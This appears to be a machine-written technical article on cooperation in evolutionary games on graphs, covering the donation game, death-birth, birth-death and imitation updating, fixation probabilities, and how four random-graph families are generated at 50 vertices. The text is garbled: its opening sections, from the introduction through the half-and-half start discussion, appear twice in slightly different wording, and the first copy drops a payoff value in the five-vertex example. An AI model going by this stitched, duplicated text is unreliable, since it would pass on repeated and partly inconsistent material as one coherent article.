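# How Barabási–Albert, Erdős–Rényi, random regular and Watts–Strogatz networks affect the evolution of cooperation

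## Cooperation, graphs and fixation

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which an individual's success depends on what others do. Individuals play a game, and strategies with higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Cooperation is hard to explain because a strategy that lowers its bearer's payoff to help someone else should die out. One possible explanation is that real individuals interact only with their neighbours, not with everybody. A graph represents individuals as points (vertices) and joins neighbours with lines (edges). A vertex's degree is its number of neighbours. In evolutionary games on graphs, play and replacement happen only along edges, and researchers study whether cooperators can then take over.

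### The donation game

Most of this work uses the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing.

| Payoff to the row player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the notation of *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014), T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. A Prisoner's Dilemma is any game with T > R > P > S, and the donation game qualifies because b > b − c > 0 > −c. In the donation game, unlike the general Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from cooperation to defection always saves exactly c, whatever the partner does.

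In a well-mixed population, where anyone is equally likely to meet anyone, defectors always earn more than cooperators. If there are five of each, with b = 4 and c = 1, a cooperator can meet four other cooperators and five defectors, so it averages (4 × 3 − 5 × 1)/9, or about 0.78, per partner. A defector can meet five cooperators and four other defectors, so it averages (5 × 4)/9, or about 2.22. The general payoff formulas in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) imply that a defector's lead in a population of N is c + b/(N − 1), however many cooperators there are. The second term arises because a cooperator cannot be its own partner. Yet all ten individuals would average 3 if they all cooperated, and nothing if they all defected.

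A well-mixed population corresponds to the complete graph, in which everyone is everyone's neighbour. With fewer edges, cooperators can end up mostly next to other cooperators. Whether that is enough for them to survive depends on the rule for who replaces whom.

### One step of evolution on five vertices

Put five individuals in a row, numbered 1 to 5, each tied to the next. Vertices 1 and 2 hold cooperators, and 3, 4 and 5 hold defectors. Keep b = 4 and c = 1, and let each individual add up its payoffs over all its neighbours, as Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, do. (Allen and Nowak average instead, which makes a difference once degrees differ.)

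Vertex 1 has one neighbour, a cooperator, and earns 4 − 1 = 3. Vertex 2 receives 4 from vertex 1 and gives up 1 for each of its two neighbours, so it earns 2. Vertex 3, the defector on the border, receives 4 from vertex 2 and gives up nothing. Vertices 4 and 5 earn 0.

A common way to convert payoff into reproductive success is to set fitness = 1 + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. With w = 0.1, the five fitnesses are 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0. The number of cooperators can change in the next step only if a cooperator replaces the defector at vertex 3 or a defector replaces the cooperator at vertex 2.

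Under **death-birth updating**, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Vertex 3 dies with probability 1/5. Vertices 2 and 4 then compete for its place, and the cooperator wins with probability 1.2/2.2. If vertex 2 dies instead, vertices 1 and 3 compete, and the defector wins with probability 1.4/2.7.

Under **birth-death updating**, reproduction comes first. Each vertex reproduces with probability equal to its share of the total fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Vertex 2 reproduces with probability 1.2/5.9, and its offspring replaces vertex 3 half the time. Vertex 3 reproduces with probability 1.4/5.9, and its offspring replaces vertex 2 half the time.

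**Imitation updating.** A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, choosing among itself and its neighbours with probability proportional to fitness. If vertex 3 updates, the candidates are itself (fitness 1.4), vertex 2 (1.2) and vertex 4 (1.0), so it becomes a cooperator with probability 1.2/3.6. If vertex 2 updates, it becomes a defector with probability 1.4/3.9.

| Rule | Chance that cooperators gain vertex 3 | Chance that they lose vertex 2 | Either chance if payoffs had no effect |
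|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| Birth-death | 0.102 | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| Imitation | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.067 |

With the same graph, players and payoffs, cooperators are more likely to advance than retreat under death-birth, and more likely to retreat under birth-death and imitation. The border defector, vertex 3, has the highest payoff in the row because it exploits vertex 2. Under birth-death, that payoff makes it more likely to replace vertex 2. Under death-birth, vertex 3's payoff no longer counts once it dies, and vertex 2 competes for the empty place only with vertex 4, which has no cooperator to exploit. Imitation falls between the two because vertex 3's own fitness still counts when it reconsiders its strategy. More generally, Ohtsuki and colleagues note that only payoffs right at the boundary matter under birth-death, while the payoffs of individuals one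 place further back also matter under the other two rules.

This example shows why a claim that a graph "promotes cooperation" is incomplete without the update rule. It covers only one step on a row of five nodes, so it proves nothing about larger graphs.

Below, "imitation updating" always means the rule in the table, although the word "imitation" is also used more broadly. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey, uses it for a wide class of rules that differ in whom an individual copies and with what probability. Many simulations use one of these rules, pairwise comparison, in which an individual looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the difference in their payoffs. On the row of five, pairwise comparison behaves like birth-death updating, since vertices 2 and 3 again compete directly.

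### Fixation, and why the benchmark is 1/N

Without mutation, the population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors by chance, and then stays that way. A strategy that has taken over the whole population has reached fixation. Its fixation probability is the probability that it takes over from a stated start, usually a single mutant on a random vertex. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) still uses this measure, for one randomly placed cooperator in the donation game with death-birth updating.

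A fixation probability needs a baseline, and the natural one is the fixation probability of a neutral mutant, whose strategy has no effect on its success. Eventually, the whole population will have inherited its strategy from one of the N individuals present at the start. Their probabilities of being that ancestor sum to 1, so a neutral mutant placed on a random vertex has a fixation probability of 1/N.

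The 1/N benchmark assumes that the mutant starts on a random vertex. A neutral mutant's chance of fixation is proportional to the degree of its starting vertex under death-birth and to the inverse of that degree under birth-death (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Mixed updating in structured populations*). On a star with one hub and six leaves, a neutral mutant at the hub therefore fixes with probability 1/2 under death-birth and 1/37 under birth-death. Under death-birth, the hub's offspring replaces every leaf that dies, whereas under birth-death, every leaf's offspring replaces the hub. Averaged over all seven starting vertices, the probability is 1/7 under both rules. An experiment that always started the mutant on a hub and compared the result with 1/N would measure the effect of the starting vertex.

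### Weak and strong selection

Most of the exact mathematics concerns weak selection, the limit in which w approaches zero and payoffs barely change anyone's success. The fixation probability is then 1/N plus a small correction proportional to w, and theorists need only the sign of the correction. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify the limit biologically by noting that the game is just one of many factors that affect fitness. Under strong selection, where payoffs are large compared with the baseline, the formulas are no longer guaranteed to hold, and researchers use simulations instead.

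Weak selection changes fixation probabilities only slightly in the ten-person population. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, gives the exact fixation probability for a well-mixed population in which the offspring of a parent chosen by fitness replaces a random individual. With b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a lone cooperator among nine defectors fixes with probability of about 0.094, and a lone defector among nine cooperators with probability of about 0.107. The neutral value is 0.1. Distinguishing 0.094 from 0.100 by simulation takes many runs.

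### The four verdicts

It is always worth testing both strategies as mutants, as in the last example. Each lone mutant can have a fixation probability above or below 1/N, which gives four combinations. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) introduced the names for them.

| | Lone defector below 1/N | Lone defector above 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| **Lone cooperator above 1/N** | Selection favours cooperators | Selection favours change |
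| **Lone cooperator below 1/N** | Selection opposes change | Selection favours defectors |

The ten-person population is in the bottom right, where selection favours defectors. When selection favours change, each strategy is good at invading the other. Whichever strategy is already established tends to stay when selection opposes change.

Population size alone can change which strategy selection favours. Taylor and colleagues give a well-mixed example in which strategy A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while strategy B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. Selection favours B in populations of up to 30, opposes change from 31 to 50, and favours A above 50. Conclusions drawn from a single small population therefore call for some caution.

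In the donation game under weak selection, the two "change" verdicts cannot occur. Compared with a cooperator, a defector withholds b from each neighbour and saves c on each, whatever the neighbours' strategies. Switching from cooperation to defection therefore has the opposite effect on payoffs to switching the other way, so any correction that raises a lone cooperator's fixation probability above 1/N lowers a lone defector's below it by the same amount. For example, the 0.094 and 0.107 above are nearly the same distance from 0.1. The "change" verdicts can occur when selection is stronger or when the effect of switching depends on the neighbours' strategies. Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks*, need all four verdicts for their model, in which players move about and meet in groups. Their graphs have 50 vertices, so 1/N = 0.02.

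Cooperation is also called "favoured" in a looser sense, when a lone cooperator is more likely to fix than a lone defector. Allen and Nowak use this definition, and *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) uses it too. It agrees with the 1/N definition for the donation game under weak selection. In other cases the two can differ, because a lone cooperator can be more likely to fix than a lone defector even when both fixation probabilities are below 1/N.

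### Starting from one mutant or from half and half

A large share of simulation studies start with cooperators scattered over half the vertices rather than with one mutant. They run the process for a long time and report the final fraction of cooperators. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe this start as recurrent in numerical studies and use it themselves. In addition to their single-mutant tests, Erovenko and Broom start with half cooperators and half defectors, run the process until fixation, and compare the cooperators' chance of fixation with 1/2.

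Fixation probability from a single mutant and fixation probability from a half-and-half start can give opposite verdicts on the same strategy. Consider a type of cooperator that declines when its share of the population is below some threshold and spreads when its share is above it. Nowak and colleagues prove that in a large well-mixed population under weak selection, a single such mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N only if the threshold is below one third. By the same calculation, cooperators that start as half the population are more likely than not to take over whenever the threshold is below one half. At a threshold of 0.4, cooperation is therefore favoured from the half-and-half start but not from a single mutant.

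Graphs can create such thresholds where the game has none. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with pairwise comparison on graphs of 1,000 vertices and mean degree 4, and tracked whether cooperators tended to increase or decrease at each level of abundance. They found a threshold on Barabási–Albert graphs, which have a few hubs with many neighbours. Isolated cooperators have difficulty spreading because they must first occupy the hubs, but once they do, cooperation spreads quickly. With payoffs equivalent to b/c = 5, two runs that both started with half cooperators ended differently, one with all cooperators and the other with all defectors. Cooperators hold about half the hubs from the outset in such runs, so I expect this test to make Barabási–Albert graphs look more favourable to cooperation than a single-mutant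 test would.

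## Cooperation, graphs and fixation

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which an individual's success depends on what others do. Individuals play a game, and strategies that earn more leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Cooperation is hard to explain in this setting, because a strategy that lowers an individual's own payoff to help someone else should die out. One possible explanation is that real individuals interact only with their neighbours rather than with the whole population. In a graph of the population, vertices (points) represent individuals, edges (lines) represent the ties between them, and a vertex's degree is its number of neighbours. Evolutionary games on graphs restrict play and replacement to edges, and researchers use them to study whether cooperators can then take over.

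### The donation game

Much of this work uses the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays no cost and provides no benefit.

| Payoff to the row player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the notation of *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014), T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. A Prisoner's Dilemma is any game with T > R > P > S, which the donation game satisfies because b > b − c > 0 > −c. In the donation game, unlike in Prisoner's Dilemmas generally, switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff by exactly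 c whatever the partner does.

In a well-mixed population, where anyone is equally likely to meet anyone, defectors always earn more than cooperators. Take ten individuals, five of each kind, with b = 4 and c = 1. Each cooperator can meet four other cooperators and five defectors, so its average payoff per partner is (4 × 3 − 5 × 1)/9, or about 0.78. Each defector can meet five cooperators and four other defectors, so it averages (5 × 4)/9, or about 2.22. From the general payoff formulas that Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) give in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, the defector's lead works out at c + b/(N − 1) in a population of N, however many cooperators there are. The second term arises because a cooperator cannot be its own partner. Even so, all ten individuals would average 3 per partner if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected.

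A well-mixed population corresponds to a complete graph, in which everyone is everyone else's neighbour. Removing edges can leave cooperators mostly next to other cooperators. Whether that is enough for them to survive depends on the update rule, which determines who replaces whom.

### One step of evolution on five vertices

Put five individuals in a row, numbered 1 to 5, each tied to the next. Vertices 1 and 2 hold cooperators, and 3, 4 and 5 hold defectors. Keep b = 4 and c = 1, and let each individual add up its payoffs over all its neighbours, as Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) do in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. (Allen and Nowak average instead, which makes a difference once degrees differ.)

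Vertex 1 has one neighbour, a cooperator, so its payoff is 4 − 1 = 3. Vertex 2 receives 4 from vertex 1 and loses 1 for each of its two neighbours, so its payoff is 2. Vertex 3, the defector on the border, receives 4 from vertex 2 and loses nothing, so its payoff is 4. Vertices 4 and 5 have payoffs of 0.

A common way to convert payoff into reproductive success is to set fitness = 1 + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. With w = 0.1, the five fitnesses are 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0. The number of cooperators can change in the next step only if a cooperator takes vertex 3 or a defector takes vertex 2.

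Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and one of its neighbours fills the empty place, with probability proportional to fitness. Vertex 3 dies with probability 1/5. Vertices 2 and 4 then compete for its place, and the cooperator wins with probability 1.2/2.2. If vertex 2 dies instead, vertices 1 and 3 compete, and the defector wins with probability 1.4/2.7.

Under birth-death updating, a vertex is first chosen to reproduce with probability equal to its share of the total fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Vertex 2 reproduces with probability 1.2/5.9 and vertex 3 with probability 1.4/5.9. In each case, the offspring has a 1/2 chance of replacing the other vertex.

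In imitation updating, a random individual reconsiders its strategy. It either keeps its own or copies a neighbour's, choosing among itself and its neighbours with probability proportional to fitness. If vertex 3 reconsiders, the candidates are itself (fitness 1.4), vertex 2 (1.2) and vertex 4 (1.0), so it becomes a cooperator with probability 1.2/3.6. If vertex 2 reconsiders, it becomes a defector with probability 1.4/3.9.

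| Rule | Chance that cooperators gain vertex 3 | Chance that they lose vertex 2 | Either chance if payoffs had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| Birth-death | 0.102 | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| Imitation | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.067 |

With the same graph, players and payoffs, cooperators are therefore more likely to advance than retreat under death-birth, and more likely to retreat under birth-death and imitation. The border defector, vertex 3, has the highest payoff in the row because it exploits vertex 2. Under birth-death, that payoff competes directly with vertex 2's. Under death-birth, vertex 3's payoff no longer counts once it dies, and vertex 2 competes for the empty site only with vertex 4, which has no cooperator to exploit. Imitation falls between the two because vertex 3's own fitness still counts when it reconsiders its strategy. More generally, Ohtsuki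 and colleagues point out that only payoffs right at the boundary matter under birth-death, while the payoffs of individuals one place further back also matter under death-birth and imitation.

One step on a row of five proves nothing about larger graphs, but it shows why a claim that some graph "promotes cooperation" is incomplete without the update rule.

"Imitation updating" below always means the rule in the table, but *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey, uses "imitation" for a wide class of rules that differ in whom an individual copies and with what probability. Many simulations use one of these rules, pairwise comparison, in which an individual compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the difference in their payoffs. On the row of five, this rule behaves like birth-death, since vertices 2 and 3 again compete directly.

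### Fixation, and why the benchmark is 1/N

Without mutation, chance eventually makes the population all cooperators or all defectors, and it stays that way. A strategy reaches fixation when the whole population has adopted it, and its fixation probability is the chance of this happening from a given starting state, usually a single mutant on a random vertex. This measure is still in use. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026), for example, uses the fixation probability of one randomly placed cooperator in the donation game with death-birth updating.

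The natural baseline for a fixation probability is that of a neutral mutant, whose strategy has no effect on success. Eventually, the whole population will trace its strategy back to one of the N individuals present at the start. Their chances of being that ancestor add up to 1, so a neutral mutant on a random vertex has the average chance, 1/N.

Random placement matters because a neutral mutant's chance of fixation depends on where it starts. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixed updating in structured populations* that this chance is proportional to the degree of the starting vertex under death-birth updating, and to the inverse of that degree under birth-death. On a star with one hub and six leaves, a neutral mutant at the hub therefore fixes with probability 1/2 under death-birth and 1/37 under birth-death. The hub's offspring replace every leaf that dies under death-birth,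 whereas under birth-death the offspring of every leaf replace the hub's occupant. Averaged over all seven starting vertices, the probability is exactly 1/7 under both rules. If an experimenter always placed the mutant on a hub, a difference between the result and 1/N could therefore be due to the starting place.

### Weak and strong selection

Most exact results assume weak selection, the limit in which w approaches zero and payoffs barely affect anyone's success. The fixation probability is then 1/N plus a small correction proportional to w, and theorists need only the sign of that correction. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify the limit on the biological grounds that the game is just one of many things that affect fitness. Under strong selection, where payoffs are large compared with the baseline, the weak-selection formulas may not hold, and researchers mostly use simulations.

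The ten-person population shows how small the weak-selection effects are. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues) gives the exact fixation probability for a well-mixed population in which the offspring of a parent chosen by fitness replaces a random individual. With b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a lone cooperator among nine defectors reaches fixation with probability of about 0.094, and a lone defector among nine cooperators with probability of about 0.107, compared with a neutral value of 0.1. Distinguishing 0.094 from 0.100 by simulation takes many runs.

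### The four verdicts

Either strategy can be the lone mutant, as in the last example. Each mutant's fixation probability can be above or below 1/N, which gives four combinations. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues named these combinations in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2004).

| | Lone defector below 1/N | Lone defector above 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator above 1/N | Selection favours cooperators | Selection favours change |
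| Lone cooperator below 1/N | Selection opposes change | Selection favours defectors |

The ten-person population is in the bottom right, where selection favours defectors. Selection can also favour change, meaning that each strategy is good at replacing the other, or oppose it, meaning that whichever strategy is established tends to stay.

Population size alone can change the direction of selection. In a well-mixed example from Taylor and colleagues, strategy A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while strategy B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. Selection favours B in populations of up to 30, opposes change from 31 to 50, and favours A above 50. This is a reason for some caution about conclusions drawn from a single small population.

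In the donation game under weak selection, the categories "favours change" and "opposes change" do not occur. Compared with a cooperator, a defector withholds b from each neighbour and saves c on each, whoever the neighbours are. A cooperator differs from a defector by the same amounts with the signs reversed, so selection moves the fixation probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector equally far from 1/N in opposite directions. (The 0.094 and 0.107 above are nearly the same distance from 0.1.) Both categories can occur when selection is stronger or the game lacks this symmetry. *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks* (Erovenko and Broom, 2023), in which players move about and meet in groups, uses all four categories, with 1/N = 0.02 for its 50-vertex graphs.

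"Favoured" also has a second meaning. Allen and Nowak call cooperation favoured when a lone cooperator is more likely to fix than a lone defector, and *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) uses the same comparison. The two definitions agree for the donation game under weak selection. Elsewhere they can differ, because a lone cooperator can be more likely to fix than a lone defector even when both fixation probabilities are below 1/N.

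### Starting from one mutant or from half and half

Many simulation studies start with cooperators scattered over half the vertices instead of a single mutant, run the process for a long time and report the share of cooperators at the end. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) use this start in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* and describe it as recurrent in numerical work. Alongside their single-mutant tests, Erovenko and Broom also start with half cooperators, but they run the process until fixation and compare the cooperators' fixation probability with 1/2.

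The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose a cooperative strategy declines when its share of the population is below a threshold and grows when it is above. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues prove that in a large well-mixed population under weak selection, a lone mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N only if this threshold is below one third. The same kind of calculation for a population that starts half cooperators gives them a better than even chance of fixation whenever the threshold is below one half. A strategy with a threshold of 0.4 is therefore disfavoured by the first measure but favoured by the second.

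Graphs can create such thresholds where the game itself has none. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with pairwise comparison on graphs of 1,000 vertices and mean degree 4, and tracked whether cooperators tended to increase or decrease at each level of abundance. They found a threshold on Barabási–Albert graphs, which have a few hubs with many neighbours. Isolated cooperators struggle at first because they must take over the hubs, but cooperation spreads quickly once they do. Of two runs that started with half cooperators and payoffs equivalent to b/c = 5, one ended with all cooperators and the other with all defectors. Starting with half cooperators puts them on about half the hubs, so it probably makes Barabási–Albert graphs look more favourable to cooperation than a test starting from a single mutant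 would.

On random regular graphs, where every vertex has the same degree, Pinheiro and colleagues found that cooperators above a very low level increase while they are scarce and decrease once they are common, so the population hovers around a mixture. Only all-cooperator and all-defector states are permanent, but fixation can take so long that the simulation stops first. The reported share of cooperators may then be substantial even though neither strategy has fixed, and we can infer little from it about whether a single cooperator's fixation probability would have exceeded 1/N.

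Studies that differ in their starting point often also differ in the strength of selection. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* describes two earlier results. One found that under strong selection, graphs with very unequal degrees greatly improve the survival of cooperation. The other gave a simple condition on b and c for a single cooperator to have a chance. The two results could rank graphs differently and both be correct.

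Barabási–Albert graphs develop hubs as they grow. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, every pair of vertices is joined with the same probability, and in random regular graphs, every vertex has the same degree. Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring, and some of the edges are then rewired. A family helps cooperation if cooperators have a better chance on it than on a complete graph of the same size, or than on another family with the same mean degree. Which families help, and under which update rules, payoffs and strengths of selection? How can we tell, when much of the evidence comes from simulations on a limited number of sample graphs?

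## Building the four kinds of random graph

Each of the four kinds of graph is built by a random procedure, so running it twice with the same settings gives two different graphs. The procedures below follow NetworkX (2026), a Python library that Erovenko and Broom, among many others, use for their simulations. Every graph in this section has N = 50 vertices, which is small enough that software details can matter even if they would have a negligible effect in a graph of a million vertices.

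Four quantities are enough to compare the resulting graphs. Mean degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of vertices. The standard deviation of the degrees measures degree heterogeneity, which is how much the number of neighbours varies between vertices. A vertex's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are also neighbours of each other, and the graph's coefficient is the average over all vertices. Path length is the number of edges on the shortest route between two vertices, averaged over all pairs. The complete graph on 50 vertices has mean degree 49, standard deviation 0, clustering coefficient 1 and path length 1.

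### Barabási–Albert

1. Start with a star: one centre joined to m leaves.
2. Add a new vertex and join it to m different existing vertices, picking each with probability proportional to its current degree.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are N vertices.

For step 2, the software keeps a list in which each vertex appears once for each of its neighbours, and draws from the list until it has m different vertices.

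The initial star has m edges, and each of the N − m − 1 later vertices adds m more, so the graph has m(N − m) edges and a mean degree of 2m(N − m)/N. At N = 50, the mean degree is 1.96 for m = 1, 5.64 for m = 3 and 10.56 for m = 6. With m = 1 the graph is a tree, so it has exactly one path between any two vertices and no clustering. Papers often give the mean degree as 2m, as Ohtsuki and colleagues do, which is right for large N. At N = 50 the true value is lower by 0.36 when m = 3 and by 4 when m = 10. The mean degree falls as m rises above 25, and at m = 49 the graph is just the initial star.

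Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, designed the model to explain why a few web pages or film actors have enormous numbers of links. After t steps there are about mt edges, so there are about 2mt edge ends. A vertex with degree d receives each of the m new edges with probability d/(2mt), so its degree grows at a rate of d/(2t). The solution is d = m√(t/s) for a vertex that arrived at step s, so early vertices become hubs. Since arrival times are evenly spread, the fraction of vertices with degree above d is m²/d², which gives the distribution P(d) = 2m²/d³. This is a power law, so doubling the degree makes it eight times rarer at any scale. When Barabási and Albert kept the growth but attached new vertices to existing ones with equal probability, the tail became exponential and large hubs disappeared.

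Fifty vertices are too few to show a power-law tail. With m = 3, the formula gives the oldest vertex about 3√50, or 21, neighbours, so the degrees span only a factor of seven. About five vertices have degree 10 or more, and about one has degree 20 or more, which is too little data to tell a power law from an exponential. Barabási and Albert plotted the model with 150,000 and 200,000 vertices and m = 5, where the same formula puts the largest degree near 2,000. They also note that the 306 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* are few enough to limit the data severely. A 50-vertex Barabási–Albert graph does have hubs, which may well affect cooperation, but it is too small to justify calling it "scale-free".

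Raising m adds edges throughout the graph and enlarges the hubs. At m = 3 the standard deviation of the degrees is about 4 and the path length is between 2 and 2.5. Clustering is roughly 0.2, which is high for a graph with no built-in tendency to form triangles. It is this high because a vertex's neighbours often include a hub, and the biggest hub is joined to a third or more of the vertices.

### Erdős–Rényi

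1. Start with N vertices and no edges.
2. Go through all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of vertices (1,225 of them at N = 50) and join each pair with probability p, independently of the others.

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each vertex is joined to each of the other N − 1 vertices independently with probability p, so the mean degree is p(N − 1) and the standard deviation of the degrees is √((N − 1)p(1 − p)). For N = 50 and p = 0.1, these are 4.9 and 2.1. Clustering is p, because two neighbours of a vertex are as likely to be joined as any other pair. Path length is close to ln N divided by the logarithm of the mean degree. Raising p therefore increases density and clustering and shortens paths together, until p = 1 gives the complete graph.

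The number of edges is random. At p = 0.1 it averages 122.5 with a standard deviation of 10.5, so the mean degree of a sample usually falls between about 4.1 and 5.7. NetworkX also offers a version that fixes the number of edges and chooses uniformly among all graphs with that number, which is better for holding mean degree constant.

### When the sample falls apart

An Erdős–Rényi graph may be disconnected. With 50 vertices and p = 0.1, a given vertex has none of its 49 possible edges with probability 0.9^49, or 0.0057. The expected number of isolated vertices is therefore about 0.29, and the chance of having none is about e^(−0.29), or 0.75. Larger detached pieces are far rarer, so roughly one graph in four is disconnected. The chance that ten such graphs are all connected is only about 6%. At p = 0.2, about one graph in a thousand is disconnected.

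On a disconnected graph, a mutant's descendants cannot leave the component where it started, so fixation across the whole graph is impossible. Including disconnected graphs therefore biases the comparison with the neutral benchmark. If a quarter of the samples are disconnected and a researcher averages over all of them, a neutral mutant has an average fixation probability of about 0.015 instead of 0.02, and selection appears to oppose a strategy it doesn't affect. In simulations, a run never ends if an isolated vertex and the rest of the graph hold different strategies, and death-birth updating has no rule for replacing a vertex without neighbours.

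The simplest remedy is to reject disconnected samples and draw again. This keeps N fixed but selects for denser graphs. At p = 0.1 the bias is small, since the accepted graphs have a mean degree of about 4.97 instead of 4.9. At p = 0.05 only one or two draws in a hundred are connected, and these are not typical of graphs generated at that p.

Another option is to keep only the largest connected component. At p = 0.1 this usually removes only one vertex if it removes any, while at p = 0.05 it removes four or more on average. Population size then varies between samples, and the benchmark must vary with it, because 1/49 is 2% larger than 1/50 and weak selection can produce effects not much bigger than that. The method also removes the vertices with the fewest neighbours, which trims the low end of the degree distribution.

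Ohtsuki and colleagues instead ensure that the graph is connected. They first link each vertex to a random member of the part already connected, then add edges between random pairs until the mean degree is right. In their 100-vertex graphs with mean degree 4, the first stage places 99 of the 200 edges, which form a randomly grown tree. Barabási and Albert tested this same kind of growth without preferential attachment. It tends to give earlier vertices more edges. In a 50-vertex graph, the first vertex gets 4.5 edges on average from this stage, and the last gets exactly one.

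For a comparison at p = 0.1 or above, rejection seems the best of these remedies, since its bias is slight and the benchmark stays at 1/50. Researchers should report which remedy they used and how many samples it affected.

### Random regular

1. Give each of the N vertices k stubs, or half-edges. With k = 6 there are 300.
2. Shuffle the stubs and join them in pairs.
3. If any vertex is joined to itself, or any two vertices are joined twice, throw the graph away and return to step 2.

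Mathematicians call step 2 the pairing model, or stub matching. The rejection in step 3 makes every allowed graph equally likely, because each one arises from the same number of pairings. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, stress that this equality holds only for simple graphs, which have no loops or double edges.

Exact rejection becomes slow as k grows. A random pairing contains about (k − 1)/2 loops and (k − 1)²/4 double edges on average, so the chance of having neither is about e^(−(k² − 1)/4). About one attempt in seven succeeds for k = 3, but only one in several thousand for k = 6, and for k = 12 the method is impractical. NetworkX therefore keeps the good pairs, reshuffles only the stubs from the bad ones, and starts again only when no legal pair is left. With this shortcut, the graphs are no longer all exactly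 equally likely. The theorem cited in NetworkX to justify it applies in the limit of large N, with k growing more slowly than the cube root of N, which is only 3.7 for N = 50. The bias is probably minor, but the theorem does not establish that for 50 vertices.

In a random regular graph, every vertex has the same degree k. Nk must be even, which is always true at N = 50. Clustering is about (k − 1)²/(Nk), or 0.08 to 0.09 for k = 6, and comes only from chance triangles. Path length is again between 2 and 2.5. With k = 2 the graph usually breaks into separate rings, but from k = 3 upwards disconnected samples are rare. Changing k alters the graph's density while keeping all degrees equal, so this family is the best of the four for studying the effect of degree alone.

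### Watts–Strogatz

1. Place N vertices on a ring and join each one to its k nearest vertices, k/2 on either side.
2. Go round the ring and consider each vertex's edge to its nearest clockwise neighbour. With probability β, detach the far end of the edge and attach it to a vertex chosen uniformly at random, avoiding loops and double edges.
3. Go round again for the second-nearest clockwise neighbours, and so on, until every original edge has had one chance to move.

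The mean degree stays at k for every β, because rewiring moves edges without adding or removing any. If k is odd, NetworkX uses k − 1 without warning. It also has a variant that adds shortcuts without removing any edges. The mean degree in that variant is k(1 + β), so raising β also makes the graph denser.

Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, worked out how the other quantities depend on β. Before any rewiring, the clustering coefficient is 3(k − 2)/(4(k − 1)), which is 0.6 for k = 6. A triangle survives only if none of its three edges is rewired, so clustering falls to about (1 − β)³ times its original value. For k = 6, this gives a coefficient of 0.44 at β = 0.1 and 0.075 at β = 0.5. Triangles that form by chance add a little to this, and in a graph of 50 vertices they keep the coefficient from falling below about 0.1.

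The path length of the unrewired ring is N(N + k − 2)/(2k(N − 1)), or 4.6 for N = 50 and k = 6. Rewiring shortens it much faster than it destroys clustering, since a single shortcut brings whole neighbourhoods closer together. In Barrat and Weigt's simulations, the β needed to halve the path length shrank in proportion to 1/N, so a roughly constant number of rewired edges was enough at any size. A network with high clustering and short paths is called a "small world". Rewiring has less effect on path length at N = 50, because the paths are already short. With k = 6, heavy rewiring reduces the path length from 84 to about 4 in a ring of 1,000 vertices, but only from 4.6 to about 2.3 in a ring of 50.

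The ring has only 150 edges, so β = 0.01 rewires 1.5 of them on average and leaves the ring unchanged in 22% of samples. Two graphs drawn with the same small β may therefore differ more from each other than the averages for two different values of β do.

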